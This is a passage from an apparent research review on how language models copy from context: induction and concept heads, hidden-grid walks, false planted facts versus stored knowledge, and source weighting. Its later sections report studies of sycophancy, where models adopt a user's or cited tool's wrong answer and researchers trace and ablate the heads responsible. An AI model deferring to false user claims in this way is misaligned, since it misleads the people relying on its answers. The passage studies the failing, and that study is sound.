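Ablation gave stronger evidence that the heads do different jobs. The researchers gave four models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, a list of ten words and had them produce a matching list of copies, translations, synonyms or antonyms. They ablated the chosen heads by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text.

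| Task in Llama-2-7B | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Gets much worse |

The results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but removing token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9B. The models could still copy English words after either ablation because they can copy them by token or by meaning. The separation between the two ablations' effects was weaker for single-token words, so it partly depends on whether a word has several tokens.

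Removing 32 token heads also made models paraphrase when asked to copy a sentence. The researchers chose 32 because removing more could stop the copying entirely. In Llama-2-7B, "comments to his lines" became "comments on his lines", and "in many cases" became "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. These examples don't show how often the models paraphrased.

The best evidence that concept heads carry meaning comes from translation. Researchers recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", so the inserted outputs had changed the word's meaning but not the language of the answer.

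This shows that "copying" in a language model can mean reproducing a token or carrying over a meaning, and that an experiment that scores a single token may miss some copying of meaning. It doesn't confirm the two processes that Kukreja and colleagues proposed, because both routes copy and neither filters out false content. None of these studies tested whether entrainment heads are token heads, concept heads or something else.

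### What each view predicts

The random words show that a word doesn't have to be relevant to get a boost. Meaning may still affect the size of the boost, and the three views lead to different predictions about that.

If copying simply adds a fixed amount to a word's logit, the same planted sentence should raise the log-odds of "Ottawa" over another word by the same amount, whether the question is about capitals or mangoes. This requires a comparison word that the sentence doesn't otherwise affect. Different planted words can still get different boosts, so comparing "Ottawa" with "Promotion" doesn't test this prediction.

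Model size creates a further problem for the view that the effects of copying and stored knowledge simply add together. If they did, stronger stored knowledge of Berlin would lower the log-odds of "Munich" equally with and without the false statement, so the amount the statement added wouldn't change. The fall from 6.50 to 1.07 in Cerebras-GPT therefore means that the effect of the context itself must change. Supporters of this view can accept that copying heads differ between models, but they then have to explain why the heads' effect grows for random words and shrinks for false answers.

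On the evidence view, a related fact suggests that the text is a list of similar facts, so it should make the right kind of answer more likely, as it did for the language of Argentina. A false statement suggests that the text is unreliable, so it should make wrong answers more likely, including ones that aren't in the prompt. For example, "Japan is in Africa" should raise the probability of "South America" as well as "Africa" when the model is asked where Greece is. If only "Africa" becomes more likely, the model is copying from the statement rather than using it as evidence about the text.

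If the interactive view is right, the same planted word will get different boosts before different questions, but a relevant question could make the boost larger or smaller. It could increase the boost by drawing more attention to the word, or reduce it by making the model predict the word strongly enough for a suppressing head to act. To make a prediction that could fail, supporters of this view would need to measure how much the entrainment heads attend to "Ottawa" before each question, use this to forecast the boost, and check the forecast on new questions.

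## Whether models copy local patterns or infer structure

When a text follows an unstated rule, a model can predict what comes next by copying what came next on earlier occasions, or by inferring the rule and applying it. These are hard to tell apart because the rule also produces repeated local patterns. Much of the recent dispute concerns one task, in which the hidden rule is a map of words.

### A walk on a hidden grid

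In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) put 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. The prompt listed the words in the order a random walk between neighbouring words reached them, without showing the grid. The researchers defined accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours. As the prompt got longer, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. In a later replication, it reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words.

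The model's internal states changed too. Park and colleagues averaged the states at recent occurrences of each word, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotted along the first two directions, the 16 averages came to form a grid. The researchers also measured how similar neighbouring words' states were, using the Dirichlet energy:

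$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state for word i, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues therefore proposed that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

They rejected simple copying because of the shape of the accuracy curve. If a model copied perfectly after seeing a word once, its accuracy with n words in the graph and l words of context would be about

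$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

For a ring of 50 words, this gives an accuracy of 64% after 50 words of context and 98% after 200. Llama's accuracy didn't follow this curve or the curve for a model that needs to see each word twice. But this mismatch only rules out perfect copying. On hexagonal graphs, Llama's accuracy was generally below both curves, as it would be for a model that copied unreliably.

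### What the geometry is for

An induction circuit can solve the task without a map. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so whatever followed "apple" earlier is a valid answer when "apple" appears again. Edelman and colleagues found statistical induction heads in small transformers, and these heads count transitions of this kind. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) tested the idea by switching off heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

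| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy on the grid |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| 4 induction heads | 60% |
| 32 induction heads | 40% |
| 2 previous-token heads | Below 60% |
| 32 previous-token heads | 30% |

Removing the 32 induction heads more than halved accuracy, but the plotted states still formed a grid, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Removing the 32 previous-token heads made the grid disappear, so it seems to depend on the first step of the induction circuit.

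Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads mix each word's state with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's state then contains a little of all its neighbours. To show that this could produce the map, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector $e_i$ and mixed it once with the average of its neighbours' vectors:

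$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j$$

N(i) is the set of neighbours of word i. The random vectors had no visible structure, but the mixed ones formed a clear grid because neighbouring words' vectors now contain parts of each other. For two neighbouring words in the middle of the grid, the cosine similarity rises from about 0 to 0.4, while for words on opposite sides it stays near 0.

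Arditi acknowledges that the toy model is much simpler than a transformer and that it doesn't explain why the grid appears so late. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, so mixing alone should produce the grid sooner. The ablations also leave some of the accuracy unexplained. With 32 induction heads turned off, accuracy was about twice that of random guessing and still improved as the context grew.

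Other experiments suggest that the map's directions affect predictions. Park and colleagues took the state at the last word of the walk and changed its position along only the first three directions, so that it matched a different word's position. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 68% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Jack Ransome removed three such directions from the model's states in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions made no difference. Switching off 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing.

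Neither result shows that the model uses a map of the grid, because these directions also help distinguish the 16 words from one another. An induction head relies on information about the current word, so changing or removing it would disrupt copying too. Random directions are a weak control because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space carries almost no information about these words. A better control would remove directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't reflect the grid.

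### Using the map for something else

If the model had learned a map, it might be able to use it for tasks other than continuing the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models usually predicted a valid neighbour when they had to continue the walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, although their states reflected the graph equally well. The copying account explains this easily, because the last token is then no longer a word from the walk, so an induction head can't match it with an earlier occurrence.

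In a second task, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two rows below it. The walk never goes directly between such words, so copying its transitions can't give the answer. The open models mostly did badly, but got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid. Even that score doesn't require a map of the grid, because a model could rule out the words already used. Only eight pairs of words fit the rule, and six of them served as examples, so the examples and the question used 13 of the 16 words. A model that picked one of the three unused words at random would be right a third of the time.

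Accuracy was much higher when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading reasoning models in 2025, did better when the words lay on a line but also failed on grids. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert". This makes it less likely that the model has a general map, but a model could still infer structure in a form it can use only to continue the walk.

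### Two graphs in one prompt

*Belief or Circuitry?* puts two structures in competition. Its prompts mix walks on a four-by-four grid with walks on a ring of 16 words, in segments of 100 tokens. The researchers fitted the belief curve of Bigelow and colleagues to Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on each graph, and let the prior depend on the graph's complexity:

$$b = b_0 - \lambda C$$

C is the number of bits needed to list the graph's connections, which is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. A positive λ means that the model initially gives less weight to more complex graphs. The fitted λ was positive whether or not the two graphs shared their words. The researchers argue that induction heads would treat all graphs alike, so λ would be about zero.

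With only two graphs, λ is the difference between their priors divided by 32, so any difference between the grid and the ring besides complexity could also produce it. For example, the grid has 48 possible transitions and the ring has 32, so each transition occurs about 1.5 times as often in a ring walk of the same length. A circuit that copied more strongly after more matches could therefore learn the ring sooner without any preference for simplicity. In the fit with shared words, $b_0$ also ended up at its lowest allowed value, which makes the estimate of λ less reliable. Testing many graphs, including some with equal complexity but different shapes, would help separate these explanations.

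The model also needed a longer prompt to learn the grid when more of the text came from the ring, which the researchers count as further evidence of competing beliefs. But a program that simply counted transitions would show the same delay, because a prompt of the same length would contain fewer grid steps. If the program needed 400 grid steps, it would need 400 tokens of pure grid text, 800 tokens if half came from the ring, and 1,600 if three-quarters did.

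The researchers also report that when the two graphs shared their words and each supplied half the text, both structures were visible in the model's internal states, in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that copying local transitions would have produced a single blend. But principal components are orthogonal by construction, and the researchers leave measuring the angles between the subspaces to future work. They also don't test what Arditi's mixing step would produce if each word had neighbours from both graphs.

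The study measured how closely the model's states matched the ring using normalised Dirichlet energy, where lower values mean closer agreement. The score rose from 0.785 at short context to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens. This change is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076, so the safest reading is that agreement didn't improve. Unrelated random vectors would score about 1.07 on a ring of 16 words, and one round of neighbour mixing would reduce this to about 0.40. The model's states therefore agreed with the ring somewhat at both lengths.

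### Patching and steering between the graphs

To test whether the states affect predictions, the researchers paired each grid prompt with a ring prompt ending in the same word, then copied the state at the last word of the grid prompt into the run on the ring prompt. They measured the average logit of the word's grid neighbours minus that of its ring neighbours, scaled so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the ring run behaves like the grid run. The effect was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

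By layer 30 of 32, the state at the last word contains a nearly finished prediction, so patching it into the ring run was almost bound to transfer the answer. Patching at layers 26 and 30 also favoured the grid on connections that had never occurred in the ring prompt, by 0.49 and 2.00 logits. But the patched state came from a run that had read 1,400 tokens of grid text, in which each transition would occur about 29 times on average, so that run could have produced the answer by copying transitions it had already seen.

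Steering gives the model less information about the individual prompt. Steering new ring prompts with five times the average difference between grid and ring states recovered 0.449 of the contrast between the graphs. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector calculated from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The model's states therefore contain a general signal that distinguishes grid text from ring text and influences the next word.

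The signal could reflect either the structure or how often each word occurs. A walk on the grid visits the middle words twice as often as the corners, while a walk on the ring visits all words equally. If the words kept their places across prompts, just making the middle words more likely would favour the grid. The steering vector had much less effect on connections that hadn't occurred in the prompt, and those matter most for inference. *Belief or Circuitry?* concludes that copying and structure inference work in parallel. The evidence for copying is strong, but none of these tests requires the model to infer structure.

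### Training without a reward for copying

Training experiments can show whether other kinds of in-context learning depend on copying. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about 1 billion parameters on the same text. One was an ordinary model, and the other was called Hapax. For Hapax, they left a token out of the training loss if it and the token before it had already appeared together in the same context. This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss, though they stayed in the model's input.

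Hapax copied much less than the ordinary model, with 66% lower accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences. The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that require an answer not copied from the question, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples in each prompt. The models differed significantly on 21 of these tasks. Hapax did better on 13 of the 21, and the ordinary model did better on the other eight, sometimes by a wide margin.

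| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| First letter of a word, capitalised | 38.5% | 68.6% |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.1% | 15.8% |
| News topic | 34.5% | 7.4% |
| Musician to instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% |

The ordinary model did best on tasks with only a few possible answers, where one of the examples often contains the right one. When the researchers used only examples whose answers differed from the correct one, Hapax did better on 20 of the 21 tasks with significant differences. A revised version of the paper, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), reports that Hapax did better on 13 of 22 such tasks in the standard test and 26 of 28 when the correct answer was excluded from the examples.

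The second test favours Hapax for a reason unrelated to inference. If the right answer never appears in the examples, a model that avoids repeating them has an advantage. Hapax learned to avoid repetition because its loss counted only tokens that had not followed the current token earlier in the context. An induction head's prediction was therefore wrong for every token that counted. Of the ten heads in Hapax that matched prefixes best, six lowered the probability of the token an induction head would have copied.

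The experiment still gives good evidence that a model can learn to map countries to capitals from examples without first becoming good at copying. Such abilities appeared at similar points in training in both models. Hapax also developed concept heads and function-vector heads, which carry information about the task the examples demonstrate. Some induction remained in Hapax, where one of the 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

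The results also weaken the link Olsson and colleagues drew between induction heads and in-context learning. Their measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token and the 50th, rose suddenly in the ordinary model and worsened in Hapax. But Sahin and colleagues found no significant difference between the models when neither token could have been copied. The sudden rise therefore seems to reflect copying much more than the ability to learn a task from examples.

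### From copied endings to composed ones

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where copying and inference give different answers. The prompt assigns endings to four words, for example "or" for "big", "il" for "small", "um" for "one" and "nak" for "many". It then shows three of the four combinations of size and number on made-up words, such as "zud-or-um" for "big one zud", and asks for the fourth, "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the ending from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". An induction head would also favour "wug-or-um", because "um" followed "or" in that example.

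Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the composed one and three were in between. Size didn't determine which answer a model favoured, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B composed. To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, the researchers blocked attention from the answer position to selected words and measured how the log-odds between the two answers changed. In Pythia models that copied, blocking the example's conflicting ending ("um") had about twice the effect of blocking the requested word ("many"). In models that composed, blocking the requested word had several times the effect of blocking the ending.

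Saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training show the change happening in stages.

| Change in OLMo-2-7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Requested word matters more than the copied ending | Between 336 and 630 billion |
| Picks the right form from four more often than chance | About 1.5 trillion |
| Produces the missing form without being given options | About 3.6 trillion |

By the time the model read the request, it could already produce combinations shown in the prompt. Some of the delay before the later stages may be due to the measures, because accuracy can stay low while the log-odds improve. The blocking measure also ignores the direction of each effect, so it shows which words matter more but not which answer they favour. The order was the same in some other models, but not all. In an older OLMo model, for example, control changed back and forth and settled only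 after accuracy had begun to rise.

Yang and colleagues also switched off the five heads that most favoured the copied answer. In several models this made copying less likely, but the copied answer remained the more likely one, and no group of five heads accounted for most of the effect of blocking words. They also trained a 360-million-parameter model further, with a penalty on attention from ten copying heads to the conflicting ending. Those heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still never produced the missing form. A larger model did learn to produce it after training on artificial documents containing definitions of endings followed by prompts to supply them.

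This is the clearest evidence here that the same model can both copy and infer. The composed answer never appears in the prompt, so the model can't produce it by copying a whole form, yet the copied ending still affects how strongly the model prefers that answer. Weakening the copying heads did not reveal an ability to compose, so composition seems to require something the model has to learn in training. The experiments don't show whether the two influences add, because the effects of blocking the ending and blocking the requested word are reported separately.

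### A word the walk has never visited

A better test for the graph task would withhold one word near the middle of the grid. The walk would cover the other 15 words for 1,000 steps and then move to the withheld word. An induction head would have no earlier occurrence of that word to copy from, but a model that had inferred the grid could still predict that one of the neighboring words comes next.

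The most informative neighbour of the hole is the word on the far side from where the walk entered. The other neighbours are only two steps from the entry point, so a model could favour them by mixing in information about the previous word. The researchers would compare the far word with another that is equally common and equally far from the entry point but not next to the hole. They would swap the two words between prompts to cancel out any existing preference for either. A consistent preference for the far word would be hard to explain by counting transitions. Without one, the model might still have inferred the grid but treated the new word as an interruption.

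If the model passed, researchers could use the same grid to test how inference combines with copying. Half the prompts would include an earlier visit to the new word, followed by the far word. Within each half, some prompts would use the intact grid and an equal number would rearrange the connections among the other words, so that the model could no longer infer the far word. Comparing the log-odds of the far word over the comparison word across these four conditions would show whether a copied transition adds as much when the model can also infer the answer as when it can't.

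## Repeated claims against stored knowledge and reliable sources

In the graph and word-ending tasks, the prompt contained all the information the model needed. A prompt can also contain a claim that conflicts with what the model learned in training. After the prompt "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", copying favours "Google" and stored knowledge favours "Apple".

### Heads that favour each answer

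Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied this conflict in Pythia-1.4B, using false statements about capital cities, in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They measured whether each attention head's output favoured the false answer or the known one, then made selected heads stronger or weaker. Weakening a head that favoured the known answer made that answer much rarer. Strengthening such heads was less effective at making it more common. As Campregher and colleagues point out, the model never gave the known answer more than 20% of the time.

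*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts and two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt began with "Redefine:" and a false statement, then repeated the statement without its last word. GPT-2 gave the false answer a higher probability than the known answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts. The attention heads with the largest effects all attended to the false answer, whichever answer they favoured. Those that favoured the known answer lowered the score of the false answer rather than raising the score of the known one.

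This suggested weakening the planted answer by increasing the attention these heads paid to it. When the researchers multiplied the attention weight on the planted answer by 5 in two GPT-2 heads, the share of prompts on which GPT-2 gave the known answer rose from 4% to about 50%. One of the heads was L10H7, which McDougall and colleagues had identified as a copy-suppressing head.

### Other prompts and a newer model

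Two groups at the University of Amsterdam have since repeated and extended these experiments. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found a fault in the data, which was supposed to include only facts the model knew. Even without the false statement, GPT-2 answered only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts correctly. The main result held on a corrected set, where the same intervention raised the share of known answers from 5% to about 45%.

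Many of the right answers may have been copied from the prompt rather than recalled. Campregher and colleagues found that in 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contained the right answer, as "Nintendo DS Lite" contains the name of its maker. When they multiplied the attention weights by 10, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly but only 23% of the others. For 45% of the others, it gave neither the right answer nor the planted one.

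The wording of the prompt had effects as large as those of the heads.

| Prompt for GPT-2 | Known answer, heads unchanged | Known answer, attention × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence pattern twice | 4% | 50% |
| False statement in a different pattern | 22% | 77% |
| False statement, then a question | 50% | 64% |

The first two rows come from Campregher and colleagues. The third comes from Dotsinski and colleagues, who selected their prompts differently, so it is only roughly comparable. Changing the pattern, or asking a question such as "What company developed iPhone?", removes the sequence of matching words that an induction head would continue.

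On the question prompts, suppressing the planted answer also often failed to produce the right one. Increasing the attention cut the number of planted answers from 2,171 to 175, but right answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. The number of answers that were neither planted nor right rose by 1,403. Lowering the score of "Google" makes GPT-2 answer "Apple" only if "Apple" already has the next-highest score.

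In Llama-3.1-8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the planted answer. Switching it off raised the share of known answers only from 15% to 22%, and multiplying the attention of the two heads that most favoured the known answer had a similarly small effect. The newer model may distribute this function over more heads, or the method may miss the important ones because it measures only a head's direct effect on the logits.

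Some heads also favour different answers depending on the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that favoured the planted answer when the answer was a place and the known answer when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so an analysis of the whole data set would have missed it.

### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

Researchers disagree about what the heads that favour "Apple" respond to. Ortu and colleagues treat them as part of a factual mechanism that penalises the false answer. But if they work like the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2, they penalise any answer the model is about to copy, including a true one. The original prompts can't show which account is right, because the planted answer was always false.

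Campregher and colleagues therefore replaced each false statement with the true one. If the heads suppress only falsehoods, multiplying their attention should then have no effect. But the share of right answers fell steadily in both models as the multiplier increased. At a multiplier of 10, it was below 70%, and Pythia-6.9B often continued with "the" or "also" instead. In an earlier test with false statements, multiplying the attention of random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by the same amount had changed little, so the multiplication alone probably doesn't explain the fall.

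This is good evidence that the heads also suppress true copies, though it doesn't show that they suppress true and false ones equally. The multiplier amplifies a head's existing attention, and the experiment didn't compare the unaltered heads on matched true and false statements. The result still removes the main reason for thinking that these heads detect falsehood. Strengthening them to make a model more truthful would also make it worse at using correct information in the prompt.

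### One repeat against a better source

In these prompts the false statement appeared once and had no named source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, varying both the source and the number of copies. The prompts used fictional people, buildings and products so that the models had no stored knowledge of them. Each prompt contained two tables about the same entity that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

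The researchers measured how much the model's choice moved when they labelled the tables with invented sources:

$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

Here A is the version in the first source's table. Every prompt appeared in both orders, because models often favour an answer because of its position. All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 preferred tables from government agencies and newspapers to those from named individuals and social media users. Overall, government ranked first and newspapers second.

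They then set a government table against social media users in three more ways: the same user's table appeared twice, one table listed two users as its sources, or two users each had their own copy of the table. With the original comparison, these form a two-by-two design. The table below shows the average change in source preference, in percentage points.

| | One copy of the table | Two copies |
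|---|---|---|
| **One social media user** | (baseline) | 30.0 |
| **Two social media users** | 6.2 | 33.9 |

Every model preferred the social media version when it appeared twice, even when both copies came from one user. Adding a second user without a second copy made little difference, and the models still preferred the government's version. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to agreement between sources.

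Adding the two separate effects predicts 36.2 points, close to the 33.9 observed. This only weakly supports the summing view, because the figures are changes in probability rather than log-odds and are averaged over 13 models. Source labels still had some influence when text was repeated. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither table had a source.

The models answered with a letter, A or B, so an induction head couldn't produce this result just by continuing the repeated text. Some mechanism must turn the table's repetition into a stronger preference for the matching option, but the study didn't examine the models' internals to find it.

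### Instructions and training

An instruction can weaken the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This moved the answers back towards the government's version, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking.

Training did better, although they tried it only on Gemma-3-4B. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, T, and trained a student, S, to give the teacher's answers:

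$$\text{loss} = 0.2\, D(T_{\text{once}} \,\|\, S_{\text{once}}) + 0.8\, D(T_{\text{once}} \,\|\, S_{\text{repeated}})$$

D is the KL divergence between the two models' answer probabilities. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on prompts without repetition. The second term trains the student to answer a prompt with a repeated table the way the teacher would if the table appeared once.

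The training prompts used newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test prompts used sources the student hadn't seen. The results below are for the trained student when it was also instructed to consider credibility, so they don't show the effect of training alone.

| Gemma-3-4B, percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repetition on that preference | 45.9 | 9.6 |
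| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Effect of repetition on that preference | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Before training, one extra copy of a table was enough to reverse the preference for the government source. After training, the government source stayed ahead on average, but its margin over social media was only about two points. Deleting the duplicate table would also have solved the problem here. It is unknown whether the training works on repeated claims in ordinary prose, where duplicates are harder to find.

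### Grouping records by origin

A search system may retrieve four pages that all derive from one press release. No sentence need appear twice, so a filter for exact duplicates would miss them. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, propose grouping such records by origin before the model reads them. If P is the list of groups, the combined evidence is

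$$E(P) = \sum_{G \in P} a(\text{distinct passages in } G)$$

where a is a function with a fixed maximum size. Another copy of a passage within a group changes nothing, since only distinct passages count. A new passage from the same origin can add detail, but the group still makes only one contribution. This guarantee applies to the formula. A language model reading the grouped records needn't weigh them in this way.

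The researchers gave models four 40-word passages supporting one side of a question, presented as either one record or four, with the same words in the same order. The prompt also included the opposing side's material. In the split test, all four passages came from a single document, so presenting them as four records overstated the number of origins. In the merge test, the passages came from four separate origins, so presenting them as one record understated that number.

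The outcome was the likelihood of a complete answer for the favoured side, divided by the combined likelihood of that answer and a complete answer for the other side. The table gives the results in percentage points for debate claims and for web pages.

| Model | Gain from a false split (debate, web) | Loss from a false merge (debate, web) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.4, 25.2 | 25.2, 24.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.6, 24.4 | 31.8, 31.6 |
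| Phi-4-mini | 14.5, 10.3 | 9.1, 10.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.7, 25.2 | 31.2, 26.7 |

The gains and losses were similar in size for most of the models, so four records from one document had about the same advantage over one record as four records from separate origins did. The models responded to the number of records and showed little sign of detecting from the text whether the records were independent.

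Extra headings and separators could have caused some of this. In a control, every prompt had six slots with identical labels and the same number of tokens, and the passages filled either one slot or four. Spreading the same words over four slots still increased their influence for every model and both kinds of material. Attention heads that copy repeated passages can't explain this increase, because spreading the words out doesn't add copies of them.

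Grouping works only if someone supplies the correct groups. Liu and colleagues prove that no program can always recover the correct groups from the text, because identical pages could have come from one origin or from several. In another test with fictional products, the effect of regrouping varied between models and with the order of the records.

### When the prompt states where a report came from

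The benchmark scenarios in *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) state who observed what and who only passed on a report, information that the grouped passages lacked. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report moved the model's choice by 2.0 points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation moved it by 5.7. When the second speaker had a separate observation, the choice moved by a further 58.7 points.

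Here repetition had almost no effect, probably in part because the prompt made the shared origin explicit. But the prompts in *Whose Facts Win?* also showed that both copies came from the same user. The two studies also used different models and formats, and neither tested the other's material. Even within the benchmark, sensitivity to origin depends on how the scenarios are arranged. For GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, separate observations made a difference of 42.3 points in one set of scenarios and 0.7 in another.

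Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can identify the more reliable source and still fail to follow it. They tested this with two sources that gave conflicting reports. One had been right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other in 4 of 8, and the researchers then swapped these records. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the better source's answer a probability of 7/8, so a model that always chose the more likely answer would switch answers every time the records were swapped.

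GPT-6 Sol switched every time. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time when asked, but its choices didn't change at all.

Prompts can narrow this gap in some models. In Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the records normally changed the choice by 1.0 point. Restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised this to 25.6 points. Organising those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. In the 9-billion-parameter version, the effect stayed below one point whatever the researchers added.

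### Following a user's false claim

Users also make false claims, and models often go along with them, a failing known as sycophancy. The usual explanation is that training on human ratings rewards agreement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much of it comes from a general tendency to revise answers in response to the prompt. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly on their own, and added one statement supporting a wrong answer.

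The models followed a wrong answer more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. They followed it far more often still when the prompt attributed it to an expert, an authoritative reference or several independent sources. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's.

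Stated accuracy mattered too. The prompt gave the percentage of earlier questions that the source had answered correctly, and models followed the source more often as this figure rose. The evidence view predicts a particular increase. Suppose a question has ten options and a source with accuracy p chooses at random among the wrong ones when it errs. Its support should then multiply the odds of the chosen option over any other by

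$$\frac{p}{(1-p)/9} = \frac{9p}{1-p}$$

which is 1 when p is 10%, 9 when p is 50% and 81 when p is 90%. The experiment shows the right direction but doesn't test these amounts, because it counts changed answers. Shapira and colleagues don't claim that the models follow Bayes' rule.

They also varied how the wrong answer reached the model. It was especially persuasive when it came from a lookup tool the model had called. For most of the models, it was nearly as persuasive when the user merely said that the tool had returned it. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from what the prompt says about where the claim came from.

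Telling models that only an independent grader would see their answer barely changed how often they followed the user's false claim. They should have agreed less if they were trying to please the user, so immediate approval-seeking is a less likely explanation. Training for approval could still have created a habit of agreeing that persists when the user can't see the answer.

Reducing this deference can also make models less likely to accept answers from credible sources. When the researchers added questions that the models had answered incorrectly, so that following a claim could also help, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates.

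The researchers set 1,000 weights to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, choosing them only for their role in sycophantic answers. The models then also made less use of correct information from credible sources, while their ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples hardly changed. When the researchers instead selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same as in the original set. Selecting them with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and the use of reliable sources seem to share only part of their mechanism.

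### Agreement without copied words

The result for shared weights leaves open whether the mechanism copies the user's words or carries the opinion in some other form. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examines this question in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The user states a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and the researchers replace the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a run without the opinion.

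In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's opinion begins to affect the state at the last token around layer 12, while the answer appears only from layer 17. A few attention heads in the earlier layers carry the opinion. Removing them greatly reduced agreement with the user but barely changed accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

These opinion heads scored low on both prefix matching and copying, so they aren't typical induction heads. A second test shows more directly that they don't need a word to copy. The user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming it, and the description shared no words with the answer option, but eight of the ten most important heads were the same as before. The opinion heads may be closer to the concept heads that carry a word's meaning, which could also score low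 on a test with random tokens.

When the user asked only "Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer, just four of the top ten heads were the same, and some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer.

The order of the layers suggests an interaction rather than a simple sum. Later heads normally retrieve the right option, but after the user states an opinion, they retrieve the user's option instead. The early heads therefore seem to change what the later heads retrieve, in addition to any score they add directly.

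### Where repetition wins

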